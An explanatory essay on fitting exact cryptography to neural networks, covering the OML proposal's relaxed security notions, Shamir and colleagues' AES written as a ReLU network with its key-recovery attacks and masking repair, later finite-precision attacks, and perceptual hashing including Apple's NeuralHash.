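# AI-native cryptographic primitives: fitting exact cryptography to approximate neural models

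## What cryptography assumes and how neural models compute

AI-native cryptography is a proposal to design cryptographic primitives around the way neural networks compute. Cheng and colleagues named it in 2024 in the paper that introduced OML (open, monetizable and loyal), a format for releasing AI models. Primitives are the basic building blocks of security, such as hashes, ciphers and signatures, each with a defined security property. Those in use today operate on exact strings of bits, and a single wrong bit ruins the result. Neural networks compute with rounded real numbers, and users judge them by how often they are right and how close their outputs are to the correct answer.

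For a long time the difference mattered little in practice, because few people needed both cryptography and neural models at once. In the talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA cryptosystem, says the two research areas have had almost no overlap so far, and describes cryptography as essentially digital and deep learning as essentially analog. People now need both. A client of a hosted language model receives only text. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the client cannot tell from that text which model wrote it, whether the operator compressed the model more than advertised, whether the answer stops short, or whether the operator made its random choices as promised. Model owners worry about copying, because anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes, can use them.

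### What exactness means in cryptography

A hash function turns a message of any practical length into a short string, the digest. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies functions with digests of 160 to 512 bits. It calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages that share one. Any change to the message will very probably change the digest. In practice, flipping one bit of the message flips about half the bits of the digest, in no pattern that anyone knows how to use. Digests are therefore useful only for checking exact matches, because a near match carries no information about how similar the messages are.

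Encryption uses a key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext from which someone without the key can learn nothing useful. A digital signature is a value computed from a message with the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check returns yes or no. Signers usually sign the digest of a message, so, as NIST notes, a message changed after signing fails verification.

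A commitment is a short value that binds its author to some data without revealing the data. The author can later disclose the data, and anyone can check that it matches the commitment. A company might publish a commitment to a model's weights so that it cannot later swap the model unnoticed. Binding and hiding are separate properties, and some applications need only binding. Solberg, whose system proves the outputs of models with public weights, commits to those weights with a tree of ordinary hashes that anyone can recompute from the published files.

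A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Any proof system must also be sound, meaning the verifier accepts a false claim only with a stated, small probability. Sable, the system in Solberg's paper, is sound but not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a few numbers that depend on the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak the weights of a closed model.

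Most of these proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) always give an exact answer inside the set. The simplest kind consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by p. With p = 7, the product 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. No result needs rounding, but numbers wrap around, so 5 + 4 equals 2 modulo 7. Sable uses p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, a little over two billion, and the totals inside a language model can come close to that. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, about a quarter of p. If a total could pass p, a dishonest prover might get a different computation accepted because its results agree modulo p, so Solberg has to attach bounds to every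 relation in the proof.

Cryptographers usually claim that an attack has a negligible chance of success, not that it is impossible. Each scheme has a security parameter λ, often the length of the key in bits, which Rosulek (2021), in *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, compares to a knob for tuning security to any desired level. A failure probability is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/λᶜ for every constant c. For example, 2⁻λ is negligible, but 1/λ² is not. Schneier (2026) notes in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that adding one bit to the key slightly increases the defender's work and doubles the attacker's. A single random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 in 10³⁹. Sable's soundness error, roughly the chance that any one random challenge from the verifier lets a false claim through, is 2⁻¹⁰³, about 1 in 10³¹. By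 this standard, a scheme that stops 99% of attempts is broken, since the attacker can try a few hundred times.

### How a neural model computes

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum. The results, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. In the simplest networks, the function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its output, plotted along any line through the input space, consists of straight segments joined at kinks. Many current language models use smoother functions instead of ReLU.

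In one of Shamir's examples of how such a machine can do logic, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) equals 1 when the three inputs are 1, 0, 1, and equals 0 for the other seven combinations of bits. Sums of such units can compute any function on bits. ReLU networks can also approximate any continuous function on real numbers, given one sufficiently wide hidden layer. The same hardware and weights serve both purposes, and the arithmetic does not restrict inputs to 0 or 1.

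A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its last layer produces a score for every token that might come next. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The serving program then either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

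The numbers in this process are usually floating-point numbers, which store a fixed count of significant digits together with an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a format with three significant digits, where 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 because the exact sum, 1253.4, needs five. The rounding error depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

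The effect needs no extreme values. Take double precision, the 64-bit format of most scientific computing, and add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3:

- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

None of the three numbers has a finite binary expansion, so the computer stores each one slightly off. In the upper line, 0.1 + 0.2 rounds up to 0.30000000000000004, and the excess carries into the total. In the lower line, 0.2 + 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5. The two totals are adjacent double-precision numbers, about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, stored in hexadecimal as 3FE3333333333334 and 3FE3333333333333.

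Shifting an activation inside a model by about 10⁻¹⁶ will almost never change the model's answers, and they will be just as useful if it does. But the hashes of the original and shifted values are unrelated, so someone who sees only the hashes cannot tell whether the values differ by 10⁻¹⁶ or by a million. Language models mostly run in 16-bit formats, which round much more coarsely. In the common BF16 format, for example, the neighbours of 0.6 are about 0.004 away. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

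Quantisation replaces these real-valued numbers with integers on a fixed scale. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.3172 becomes the integer 32, which stands for 0.32. An 8-bit integer can take 256 values, and a model quantised to 8 bits needs half the memory of a 16-bit one. Engineers adopted quantisation to save memory and time, but it also makes addition exact, and the order of the additions doesn't affect the result as long as the totals stay in range. Quantising the weights does not make the whole model exact, because softmax and several other steps normally stay in floating point. Solberg replaces every such step with an integer rule. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the most probable token under the integer version matches that of the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. Two other models that Solberg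 converted, from the Qwen3 family, stay within 1.6 percentage points of their originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These scores and the token counts come from different models, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a model can change many individual token choices and still perform about as well.

When people find two inputs similar, a network trained on images or text tends to give them activations that lie close together. Vaikuntanathan's *Cryptography and AI* gives the example of vision transformers, image models that compress a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a list of 768 numbers. Two photographs of the same dog should map to nearby points in that 768-dimensional space, and a photograph of a lorry to a point further away. Search engines and recommendation systems depend on this. Training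 tends to produce this pattern on ordinary data, but no theorem guarantees it for every pair of inputs.

### AI-native cryptography and its three relaxations

The OML project set out to let anyone download a model and run it locally while the owner still gets paid for its use. *OML and the Sentient Protocol* (Finch and the Sentient team, 2024) considers two conventional options and a third, AI-native cryptography. Program obfuscation would solve the problem by letting people run a program without learning how it works, but it is very far from practical use. The paper finds more promise in trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor that can hide their memory from the machine's operator. In support of AI-native cryptography, it argues that data in AI are continuous and have geometric structure, that people measure a model's performance approximately and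 on average, and that a model needs far weaker guarantees than classical schemes provide. Designers can take advantage of these looser requirements and build the new primitives with AI methods. The paper's first such primitive is the model fingerprint, a secret pair of key and response that the owner trains into a model to recognise it later.

Cheng and colleagues sort the slack into three kinds: security for AI can be transitory, average and approximate.

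Transitory security needs to protect a model only while it is worth stealing, which is not long because models age fast. Similarly, Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), in *Training AI to be Loyal*, assume that a licence covers a fixed period or number of uses, and require the fingerprints to last that long. This approach gives up the lasting secrecy that ordinary encryption needs against opponents who store ciphertext today and attack it in twenty years. The trade looks reasonable for a commercial chatbot. It looks worse for a model that has memorised private records from its training data or has a dangerous capability, because the records stay sensitive and the capability stays dangerous after a better model comes out.

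Average security tolerates a few failures. In an early experiment by the Sentient team, 70% of 1,000 fingerprints survived further training of the model. That rate would be unacceptable in a signature scheme, but an owner who can repeat a check many times can tolerate it. The owner does give up the worst-case guarantee, which matters because an average over ordinary inputs is a poor guide to security against an attacker, who will look for the failures. Average security is easier to justify when the average is over the defender's secret choices. Oh and colleagues keep their keys secret and use each one only once, because a host who has seen a key can easily remove it by further training.

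Approximate security counts partial degradation as protection. If a stolen copy of a model runs but answers noticeably worse, the owner has kept some of the model's value. Classical encryption has a stricter standard, and a cipher that leaked half of every message would be considered broken. Under approximate security, the owner has to specify how much degradation is enough, on which tasks, and after how much repair by the thief. A thief may be able to restore a damaged copy with a modest amount of further training.

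All three relaxations put the exponential gap between defender and attacker at risk. Schneier contrasts the mathematics of encryption, which greatly favours the defender, with computer security in general, where attackers and defenders are in a fast arms race. A relaxed primitive with no hardness proof belongs in the second category. It has no parameter that its designer can increase to make attacks infeasible, and people can judge its security only by the attacks they have tried.

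Most of the programme comes from the Sentient Foundation and its academic partners, including researchers at Princeton, the University of Washington and the Indian Institute of Science. Sentient calls itself an AI monetization protocol, so it has a direct interest in the conclusion that weaker guarantees are enough.

Vaikuntanathan agrees with the OML argument that cryptographers need new ideas and new hard problems for AI. He describes a clash of cultures in which cryptographers put theory first and assume adversaries are everywhere, while machine learning researchers are empirical and optimistic. But his own work keeps the classical demand for security against every efficient attacker. He and his co-authors want a map from long lists of numbers to shorter ones such that no efficient attacker can find two inputs whose distance the map badly distorts. Standard assumptions are not enough,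 so they base the construction on a new conjecture about matrices of random real numbers. The conjecture may prove false, but the example illustrates that a primitive can accommodate continuous data without settling for security that holds only on average or only for a while, two decisions that the OML argument tends to treat as one.

### Four mismatches

The trouble between the two fields comes mainly from four features of neural computation: continuous inputs, rounding, geometric structure and randomness.

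Ciphers implemented as neural networks accept continuous inputs, which allow attacks that are impossible on a digital system. A conventional cipher accepts only zeros and ones, whereas a network also accepts values such as 0.3 or −7 and returns an output. Shamir illustrates the attacker's advantage with a search problem. A black box contains a unit like the three-input one above, but with n inputs, and the attacker wants to find the single combination of bits that makes it respond. With binary queries, the search takes on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, since each zero output rules out only one combination. With real-valued queries, n attempts are enough, so a unit with 128 inputs takes 128 queries instead of roughly 10³⁸. The attacker sets all inputs to 0.5 and raises one of them by n. A positive output means that this bit is 1, and a zero means that it is 0. For the three-input unit, (3.5, 0.5,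 0.5) gives 2.5, (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) gives 0 and (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) gives 2.5, so the bits are 1, 0, 1.

Rounding mostly hurts honest parties. A server can repeat a computation faithfully and still get a different last digit, because handling more requests at once can change the order in which it adds the same numbers. Checking the result with a hash or an exact proof cannot distinguish this difference from fraud. One solution is to remove the rounding, as Solberg does by fixing an integer function and requiring the server to run exactly that function. Another is to accept any result within a tolerance, though Solberg thinks this answers a different question. A tolerance also gives a dishonest server some room to cheat, and how much depends on how far honest machines' results differ.

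A useful model needs geometric structure, which a secure hash is designed to destroy. Vaikuntanathan points out that if a system uses a network's representation of an image as a fingerprint, an attacker can fool it in two ways. They can change a picture slightly so that its representation lands far away, which evades a match, or build an unrelated picture whose representation lands close, which frames somebody. A linear map that shortens its input has the same weakness. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to x₁ + x₂ sends (0, 0) and (1000, −1000) to the same value. Random maps of this type preserve distances very well for points chosen without looking at the map, with a failure probability as small as 2⁻λ if the output is long enough. The guarantee fails for points chosen by someone who has seen the map, because they can compute a direction that it sends to zero. The straight segments and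 kinks of a ReLU network also reveal information about its weights.

Designers of cryptography specify where random bits come from and who may see them, but sampling in a language model is looser. One prompt has many legitimate replies, so a client who reruns the model and gets different text learns very little. An operator could also generate ten replies, send the one it prefers and claim it was drawn at random. Sable solves both problems by deriving the random seed from a value that the client supplies. The seed determines a number u between 0 and 1, and the candidate tokens divide that interval in proportion to their probabilities. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a u of 0.62 selects the second token. The reply is then a fixed function of the prompt, the weights and the seed, so a verifier can check it. The check works only if the operator and the verifier compute exactly the same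 boundaries between tokens, because when u is very near 0.5, a rounding difference in the first probability can select a different token.

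## A standard cipher written as a neural network

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used block cipher, a cipher that encrypts data in fixed-length blocks. AES-128 uses a 128-bit key to turn 128 bits of plaintext into 128 bits of ciphertext. Shamir, David Gerault, Anna Hambitzer and Eyal Ronen wrote AES as a ReLU network, broke that implementation and then repaired it. Their paper first appeared in February 2025 as *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*, and Eurocrypt published it in 2026 as *Deep Neural Cryptography*.

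A cipher inside a network could decrypt an encrypted input or check that a prompt comes from an authorised user. The abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* (2025) also mentions hiding a watermark in the output. The final version replaces the watermark with a secret backdoor that changes how the network behaves. On an ordinary computer, it would be simpler to run normal AES code next to the model. Shamir's practical reason for putting the cipher inside the network is that chips built only for neural networks, perhaps much faster photonic ones, may become common. His theoretical reason is that neural networks are a new model of computation, and cryptographers like to know what changes under a new model.

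### Why training fails

The usual way to make a network compute something is to train it on examples. Shamir says people have tried this many times with pairs of AES plaintexts and ciphertexts, and that it always failed. The network can memorise the pairs but can't encrypt a new block.

*Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis* (Bellini, Hambitzer et al., 2022) explains why. Once the key is fixed, each ciphertext bit is a function of the plaintext bits and could be written as a table with a row for every possible plaintext. In a good cipher this table looks random, so a network that has seen only some of the rows has to guess the others. The paper states this as a conjecture about multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of network, and supports it with experiments on small random functions. The networks never reached full accuracy on unseen rows when a function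 depended on all seven of its input bits, but part of the table was enough when it depended on fewer.

AES mixes its bits gradually, so a few rounds are easier to learn than the full cipher. After two rounds, each output bit depends on 32 of the 128 plaintext bits, and from the third round on, it depends on all 128. A network trained on two rounds still has to learn which 96 bits to ignore, and Bellini and colleagues estimate that it would need about 2⁶⁴ examples to reach 95% accuracy. They could test the estimate only on a toy AES with a 48-bit block, in which each output bit after two rounds depends on 12 input bits. A network with 2²⁴ neurons, trained on 2²⁴ (about 17 million) examples, learned one output bit of this toy cipher to 99.6% accuracy.

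The figure of 2⁶⁴ is an extrapolation from functions of 4 to 10 bits, so the exponent is rough. But AES-128 has ten rounds, and a plausible error in the estimate seems unlikely to make all ten learnable. Learning to encrypt from examples alone would also amount to breaking the cipher, which AES was designed to prevent.

### Building AES from corner functions

The alternative is to set the weights by hand. The possible inputs of n bits are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and Shamir calls a ReLU unit a corner function if it equals 1 at one corner and 0 at all the others. Before applying the ReLU, the unit adds the bits that should be 1, subtracts the bits that should be 0, and then subtracts one less than the number of 1s in the corner. For the corner 101 this gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), the unit from his search example. Any function of a few bits is then a sum of corner functions,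 one for each input on which the function equals 1.

This suits AES, because each of its operations works on only a few bits at a time. Its nonlinear step is the S-box, a fixed table that replaces one byte with another. Each of the eight output bits equals 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible input bytes, so it needs 128 corner functions. The whole S-box takes 8 × 128 = 1,024 neurons in a single hidden layer. The same method handles the multiplications by 2 and 3 in the finite field that AES uses. The remaining operation is XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ, and it needs only two neurons:

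XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x) = |x − k|

AES-128 applies 16 S-boxes in each of its ten rounds, so the S-boxes alone require 163,840 neurons, which is few compared with a modern language model.

Shamir calls this the natural implementation. It gives the same output as AES on every input made of zeros and ones. It also returns an output for any other list of 128 numbers, although AES defines no output for those inputs.

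AES can run in neural-network software without this problem. *Repurposing Neural Networks for Efficient Cryptographic Computation* (Jin, Ma and Lin, 2025) also translates AES without any training, and its version runs up to about four times as fast as earlier AES code for graphics processors. But its layers perform table look-ups and bitwise XOR on integers, so an attacker cannot enter a bit with the value 0.3. The problem arises when the network has to consist of linear maps and ReLUs on real numbers.

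### Digital and analogue attackers

Shamir sorts security problems by the machine the user has and the kind of attack the adversary can make.

| | Digital computer | Leaky digital computer | Analogue computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital attack | Standard cryptography | Unreasonable restriction | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| Analogue attack | Meaningless | Side-channel attacks | Shamir and co-authors |

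The user's data are digital in all three columns. An idealised digital computer has no leaks, so an analogue attack has nothing to act on. A leaky computer's power use or radio emissions depend on the key. Side-channel attacks measure these, and it would be unreasonable to assume that an attacker won't. Neural networks belong in the last column. A 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir considered networks that accept only zeros and ones. Shamir calls this technically correct but says the four researchers "missed all the fun".

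Moving down that column cuts the search for a secret corner from about 2ⁿ queries to n. The real-valued search works because at the centre of the cube, where every input is 0.5, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − n/2 whichever corner is secret. Raising one input by n adds n to this sum if the corresponding bit of the secret corner is 1, and subtracts n if it is 0. For n = 3, the sum moves from −0.5 to 2.5 or −3.5, so the ReLU outputs 2.5 if the bit is 1 and 0 if the bit is 0.

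### Reading the key from a nudge

Nearly every block cipher starts by XORing each plaintext bit with a key bit. In the natural implementation this step computes |x − k|, and the attacker controls x. Suppose they set x to 0.01 and then to −0.01:

- If k = 0, the results are 0.01 and 0.01.
- If k = 1, the results are 0.99 and 1.01.

If k = 0, the later layers receive the same number both times, so the two ciphertexts must be identical, whereas if k = 1 they receive different numbers and the ciphertexts usually differ. The attacker only has to compare the two ciphertexts, without knowing what the ten rounds in between do. One comparison per bit may not be enough, because the difference can occasionally disappear before reaching the ciphertext, when the units it reaches output zero for both values.

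Doing this at all 128 positions gives the first-round key, which in AES-128 is the entire key. In the sample run that Shamir and his co-authors published with their code, 512 pairs of queries, or four per key bit, recovered all 128 bits. The paper reports a 100% success rate against the full cipher. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs Eurocrypt, gave the code its "Results Reproduced" badge. The number of queries grows linearly with key length, whereas the time to try every key doubles with each added bit.

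According to Shamir, XOR built from sigmoid functions (smooth S-shaped curves) instead of ReLU has the same leak. Nudging x around 0 changes the output symmetrically if k = 0 and asymmetrically if k = 1.

The simplest version of the attack breaks AES-128, but it's less clear how fast the attack recovers longer keys. The first round of AES-256 uses only half of its 256-bit key. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, say that known attacks on the unprotected network stop at the first round key. Their own attack recovers the second in about 2³⁹ queries, which would take a few days at the 2.4 million blocks per second that the published code reaches on large batches. Five months earlier, a different Kim had claimed much more. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kim, 2026) reports full recovery for 1,000 random keys at all three AES key lengths,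 with the number of queries proportional to 128 times the number of rounds. Both papers are preprints, and their claims conflict if they assume the same access. The earlier paper lists a "synthetic oracle model" among its keywords, which suggests that the attacker in its experiments may have had more direct access to individual rounds than someone who sees only ciphertexts.

### Why clipping the inputs is not enough

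The obvious defence is to force every input into the range from 0 to 1 before it reaches the cipher. Two ReLUs per input are enough, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1.

Clipping stops both attacks described so far. In the search example, it changes 3.5 to 1, and the unit returns 0 to all three queries. The search again needs exponentially many queries, because each one can rule out at most two candidates. Inside the cube, a corner function is positive only at points whose distance from its corner, added up over all coordinates, is less than 1, and no point is that close to more than two corners. The XOR test also fails, because clipping changes −0.01 to 0, and the inputs 0 and 0.01 usually give different ciphertexts for either value of k.

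But Shamir and his co-authors found another attack that uses the S-box. The attacker starts from an ordinary plaintext and nudges bits inwards, from 0 to 0.01 or from 1 to 0.99. After the XOR, these bits are slightly off 0 or 1, whatever the key. An S-box output bit that equals 1 comes from a corner function at its peak, so the nudge changes it, while an output bit that equals 0 stays at 0.

The last claim holds only if each corner function stays at zero near the corners where it equals zero, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) does not. At the corner 100, raising the third input from 0 to 0.01 raises the output from 0 to 0.01. A steeper version, 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.5), has the same values at all eight corners and stays at zero near the seven where it equals zero.

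With such functions, a nudge leaves all eight output bits of an S-box unchanged only if the output is 00000000. The AES S-box produces this output for exactly one input byte, 01010010. So the attacker tries the 256 possible values of one plaintext byte, nudging each, until the ciphertext does not change. The S-box input must then be 01010010, and XORing it with the plaintext byte gives the key byte. For example, if the ciphertext does not change for the plaintext byte 00000011, the key byte is 01010001. Trying all the values for all 16 bytes takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 pairs of queries. The sample run of the published code for clipped inputs used the same number and again got every key bit right.

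Better clipping can't solve the problem completely. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, and a continuous function that is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1 takes every value in between, so some inputs will always reach the cipher as values between 0 and 1 instead of exact bits.

### The repair

Shamir says he and his co-authors at first doubted that any secure implementation existed, because nobody has a perfect defence against side-channel attacks either. Their solution lets fractions reach the cipher but blanks the output whenever this happens. He compares it to a theatre that fades to black while stagehands change the furniture.

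The construction wraps extra layers around any network that computes the cipher correctly on bits, and the easily broken natural implementation will do. Each input first passes through a steeper step function:

STEP(x) = 3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

This gives exactly 0 up to 1/3 and exactly 1 from 2/3 upwards, with a ramp in between. Fractions now arise only if at least one input lies between 1/3 and 2/3, a region that Shamir calls the danger zone. A separate function detects it:

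RECT(x) = 3 × (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3) + ReLU(x − 1))

RECT rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/3, stays there until x = 2/3, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. (Shamir's slides omit the factor of 3, but without it the function would peak at 1/3.) MASK is the sum of RECT over all inputs. It equals 0 if every input is 0 or 1, and is at least 1 anywhere in the danger zone.

Each output z of the cipher then passes through STEP as well, and the network subtracts the mask and applies a last ReLU:

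output = ReLU(STEP(z) − MASK(x))

In the danger zone, STEP(z) is at most 1 and the mask is at least 1, so every output is 0. Without the step, this could fail, because the cipher can produce values such as 7 when it computes on fractions, and 7 would still be positive after subtracting 1.

The attacker now learns nothing from nudging an input. If they raise it from 0 to 0.01, STEP restores it to exactly 0 and the cipher computes the usual ciphertext. The mask equals 0.03, so under any key, each 1 in the ciphertext comes out as 0.97 and each 0 stays 0.

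### What the proof guarantees

The security proof shows that an attacker with access to an ordinary AES device could work out every answer without the network. Suppose the attacker chooses any 128 real numbers. If one of them lies in the danger zone, the answer is all zeros. Otherwise, the attacker can round each number to the nearer bit, have the AES device encrypt the result, and subtract the mask, which depends only on the chosen numbers. So an attacker can learn nothing about the key from real-valued queries that they couldn't learn from binary ones.

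The network is as secure as AES against an attacker who can choose the plaintexts, though the argument does not prove that AES itself is secure. The guarantee covers every possible input, so it is much stricter than the average-case security that the OML papers consider sufficient for AI. The argument applies to any cryptographic function on bits because it uses nothing specific to AES.

The protection adds little to the cipher's size or running time. STEP and RECT take six neurons per input, and each output needs three more, so AES-128 needs about 1,150 extra neurons, not counting the few that carry the mask's value past the cipher. This is roughly the size of one of AES-128's 160 S-boxes. In benchmarks by Shamir and his co-authors, protection added 2.8% to the time to encrypt a single block and 0.3% for a batch of 10,000.

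Running AES in the network adds proportionally less time when the language model beside it is slower. In the same benchmarks, the protected cipher took 6.2 milliseconds on 2,048 tokens of text, or about 512 blocks. Llama 3.1 8B, which has about eight billion weights, took 1.79 seconds on the same number of tokens, so the cipher would add about 0.3% to its running time. The much smaller GPT-2 Large took 30 milliseconds, so the cipher would add about a fifth.

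Signature verification needs a different guarantee because it uses only a public key and has no secret key to leak. The risk is that an attacker who can't find a valid signature in bits could still find a "signature" made of real numbers that the network accepts. The security of the original scheme doesn't rule this out. With the same filters in place, the network outputs 0 for any signature in the danger zone. Elsewhere, a positive output means that the signature rounds to a valid one. As Shamir points out, anyone who could fool the protected network could therefore also forge an ordinary signature.

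### Hidden weights

In some versions of the talk, Shamir feeds the key to the network as extra inputs, and in others he stores it in the weights. In both, he assumes that the attacker can neither see nor change the key. An attacker who had the weights file could read a stored key, because the first layer computes ReLU(x − k) and the key bits would appear there as plain constants. The guarantee therefore suits a hosted service or a sealed chip. Signature verification has no secret to read, but someone who holds the weights can delete the check, which is a serious problem for permission checks attached to a released model.

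The attacker also needs a way to enter fractions. A service that accepts only text or bits rejects them, and ordinary code in front of the network can filter them out exactly, which no continuous function can do. The attack is a practical concern where users can supply real numbers directly, or where the hardware can run only the network.

Shamir makes a broader claim that I find harder to accept as stated: 

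the repair, he says, automatically protects all the other weights in the network too, because techniques that extract a model's weights by querying it cannot tell key bits from other weights. The proof limits attackers to what they could learn from binary queries. Binary queries to AES reveal nothing useful about the key, but the same queries to an ordinary classifier may reveal a good deal about its weights. The filters also blank every input with a value between 1/3 and 2/3, and a model that processes photographs needs those values.

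### Finite precision

In a comment on Schneier's post, Clive Robinson objected that today's neural networks are not analogue, because they run on digital logic and handle a finite set of numbers. Finite precision makes little difference to the attacks, since even a 16-bit format has thousands of values between 0 and 1, but it matters a great deal for the proof, which assumes exact real numbers.

Kim and Lee broke the protected version of AES-128 by exploiting this gap. They found an input value that the protection fails to round to a bit, and used it to recover the first round key in 128 queries, one per key bit. Such a value exists in all four common floating-point formats, from 16 to 64 bits, and they confirmed that the attack works in each.

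Large inputs show how rounding can produce such a value. In BF16, the numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart. Take x = 33 and round after each subtraction:

- 33 − 1/3 becomes 32.75, and 33 − 2/3 becomes 32.25.
- STEP(33) = 3 × (32.75 − 32.25) = 1.5, where the exact answer is 1.
- RECT(33) = 3 × (33 − 32.75 − 32.25 + 32) = 0, so the mask stays off.

The XOR then outputs 1.5 if the key bit is 0 and 0.5 if it is 1, so the cipher is again computing on values that are not bits. Higher precision only moves the problem to larger numbers, namely 257 in the other 16-bit format, 2,097,153 in the 32-bit format and 2⁵⁰ + 1 in the 64-bit format.

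Kim and Lee block their attack with a clamp in front of STEP that keeps every finite input between 0 and 1 in the working precision. The simple clip ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) can fail in the same way as the unprotected STEP because it subtracts two large numbers when x is large. In BF16, 258 − 1 rounds to 256, so the clip returns 2 for x = 258. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) is equivalent on exact real numbers but avoids this problem, because the outer ReLU gives 0 for any large x and the result is exactly 1.

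The clamp stops this particular attack and leaves the proof over the real numbers intact. Kim and Lee say it is still an open question whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision. Until it is, the proof applies only to exact real arithmetic, which no physical computer can perform, and networks on real computers rely on the clamp without a proof. Integer layers like those of Jin and colleagues avoid the question, but they need hardware that can do more than linear maps and ReLUs.

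## Hash functions built from neural networks

A perceptual hash turns an image, sound or video into a short value that stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone compresses, crops or recolours the file. Online services use these hashes to find copies of known material. A perceptual hash therefore has to ignore small differences, whereas Shamir's repair makes a neural network behave like a digital device, which treats a nearly correct input as a wrong one.

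A cryptographic hash must be collision resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same digest (a collision). A perceptual hash is meant to produce collisions between images that look alike, so *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) rules out only "illegitimate" collisions, between images that look different to a person. The hash has to separate such images by arithmetic, even though "looking different" has no exact definition.

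The simplest similarity-preserving hash of an input x is one bit, the sign of w·x, where w is a fixed list of weights and w·x is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The points where w·x = 0 form a flat boundary, and the bit shows which side x is on. If the boundary is random, the probability that it separates two inputs is proportional to the angle between them, so similar inputs usually get the same bit.

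Collisions are trivial to find. With w = (2, −1), the inputs (3, 1), (300, 100) and (1, −40) give 5, 500 and 42, so all three hash to +1. More boundaries give more bits, but multiplying x by 100 never changes any of them. Nearly identical inputs can also get different bits, which is the opposite error. For example, (1, 1.99) and (1, 2.01) give 0.01 and −0.01.

Placing the boundary better can make such errors rarer but can't remove them. Suppose a hash gave the same value to any two pictures that differ by less than some small amount. A long series of tiny changes can turn any picture into any other, so the hash would give every picture the same value.

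### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced that its devices would check photos for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud. NeuralHash, the perceptual hash in this system, ran a photo through a neural network that gives similar pictures similar lists of numbers. It then reduced the list to 96 bits, each a one-bit hash like the one above. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) identifies this step as hyperplane locality-sensitive hashing. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a colour photo and its black-and-white version, which have the same NeuralHash.

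Requiring all 96 bits to agree is a strict test. If the boundaries were random and independent, two lists at an angle of 9° would have a 5% chance of differing in each bit, and would match completely only 0.7% of the time. At 1° they would match 59% of the time. The network therefore has to produce lists that point in almost exactly the same direction for every altered copy of a picture.

Apple combined this hash with private set intersection, an exact matching protocol that lets two parties find the items on both their lists without revealing the others. Each phone would hold an unreadable version of the database of hashes of prohibited images, and would upload an encrypted voucher with every photo without learning whether the photo matched. Threshold secret sharing would prevent Apple from decrypting the vouchers until an account had enough matches. In Apple's example, a secret is split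 into 1,000 shares, and any ten recover it, but nine reveal nothing. Apple's staff would then review the matches and report confirmed cases to the US clearing house for such material. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

Benny Pinkas, a cryptographer whose review Apple published, said that the system combined well-established techniques (Pinkas, in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*). Those techniques control what each party can learn about the hashes, but they don't ensure that two pictures with the same hash look alike, so the protocol would process a false match as securely as a true one.

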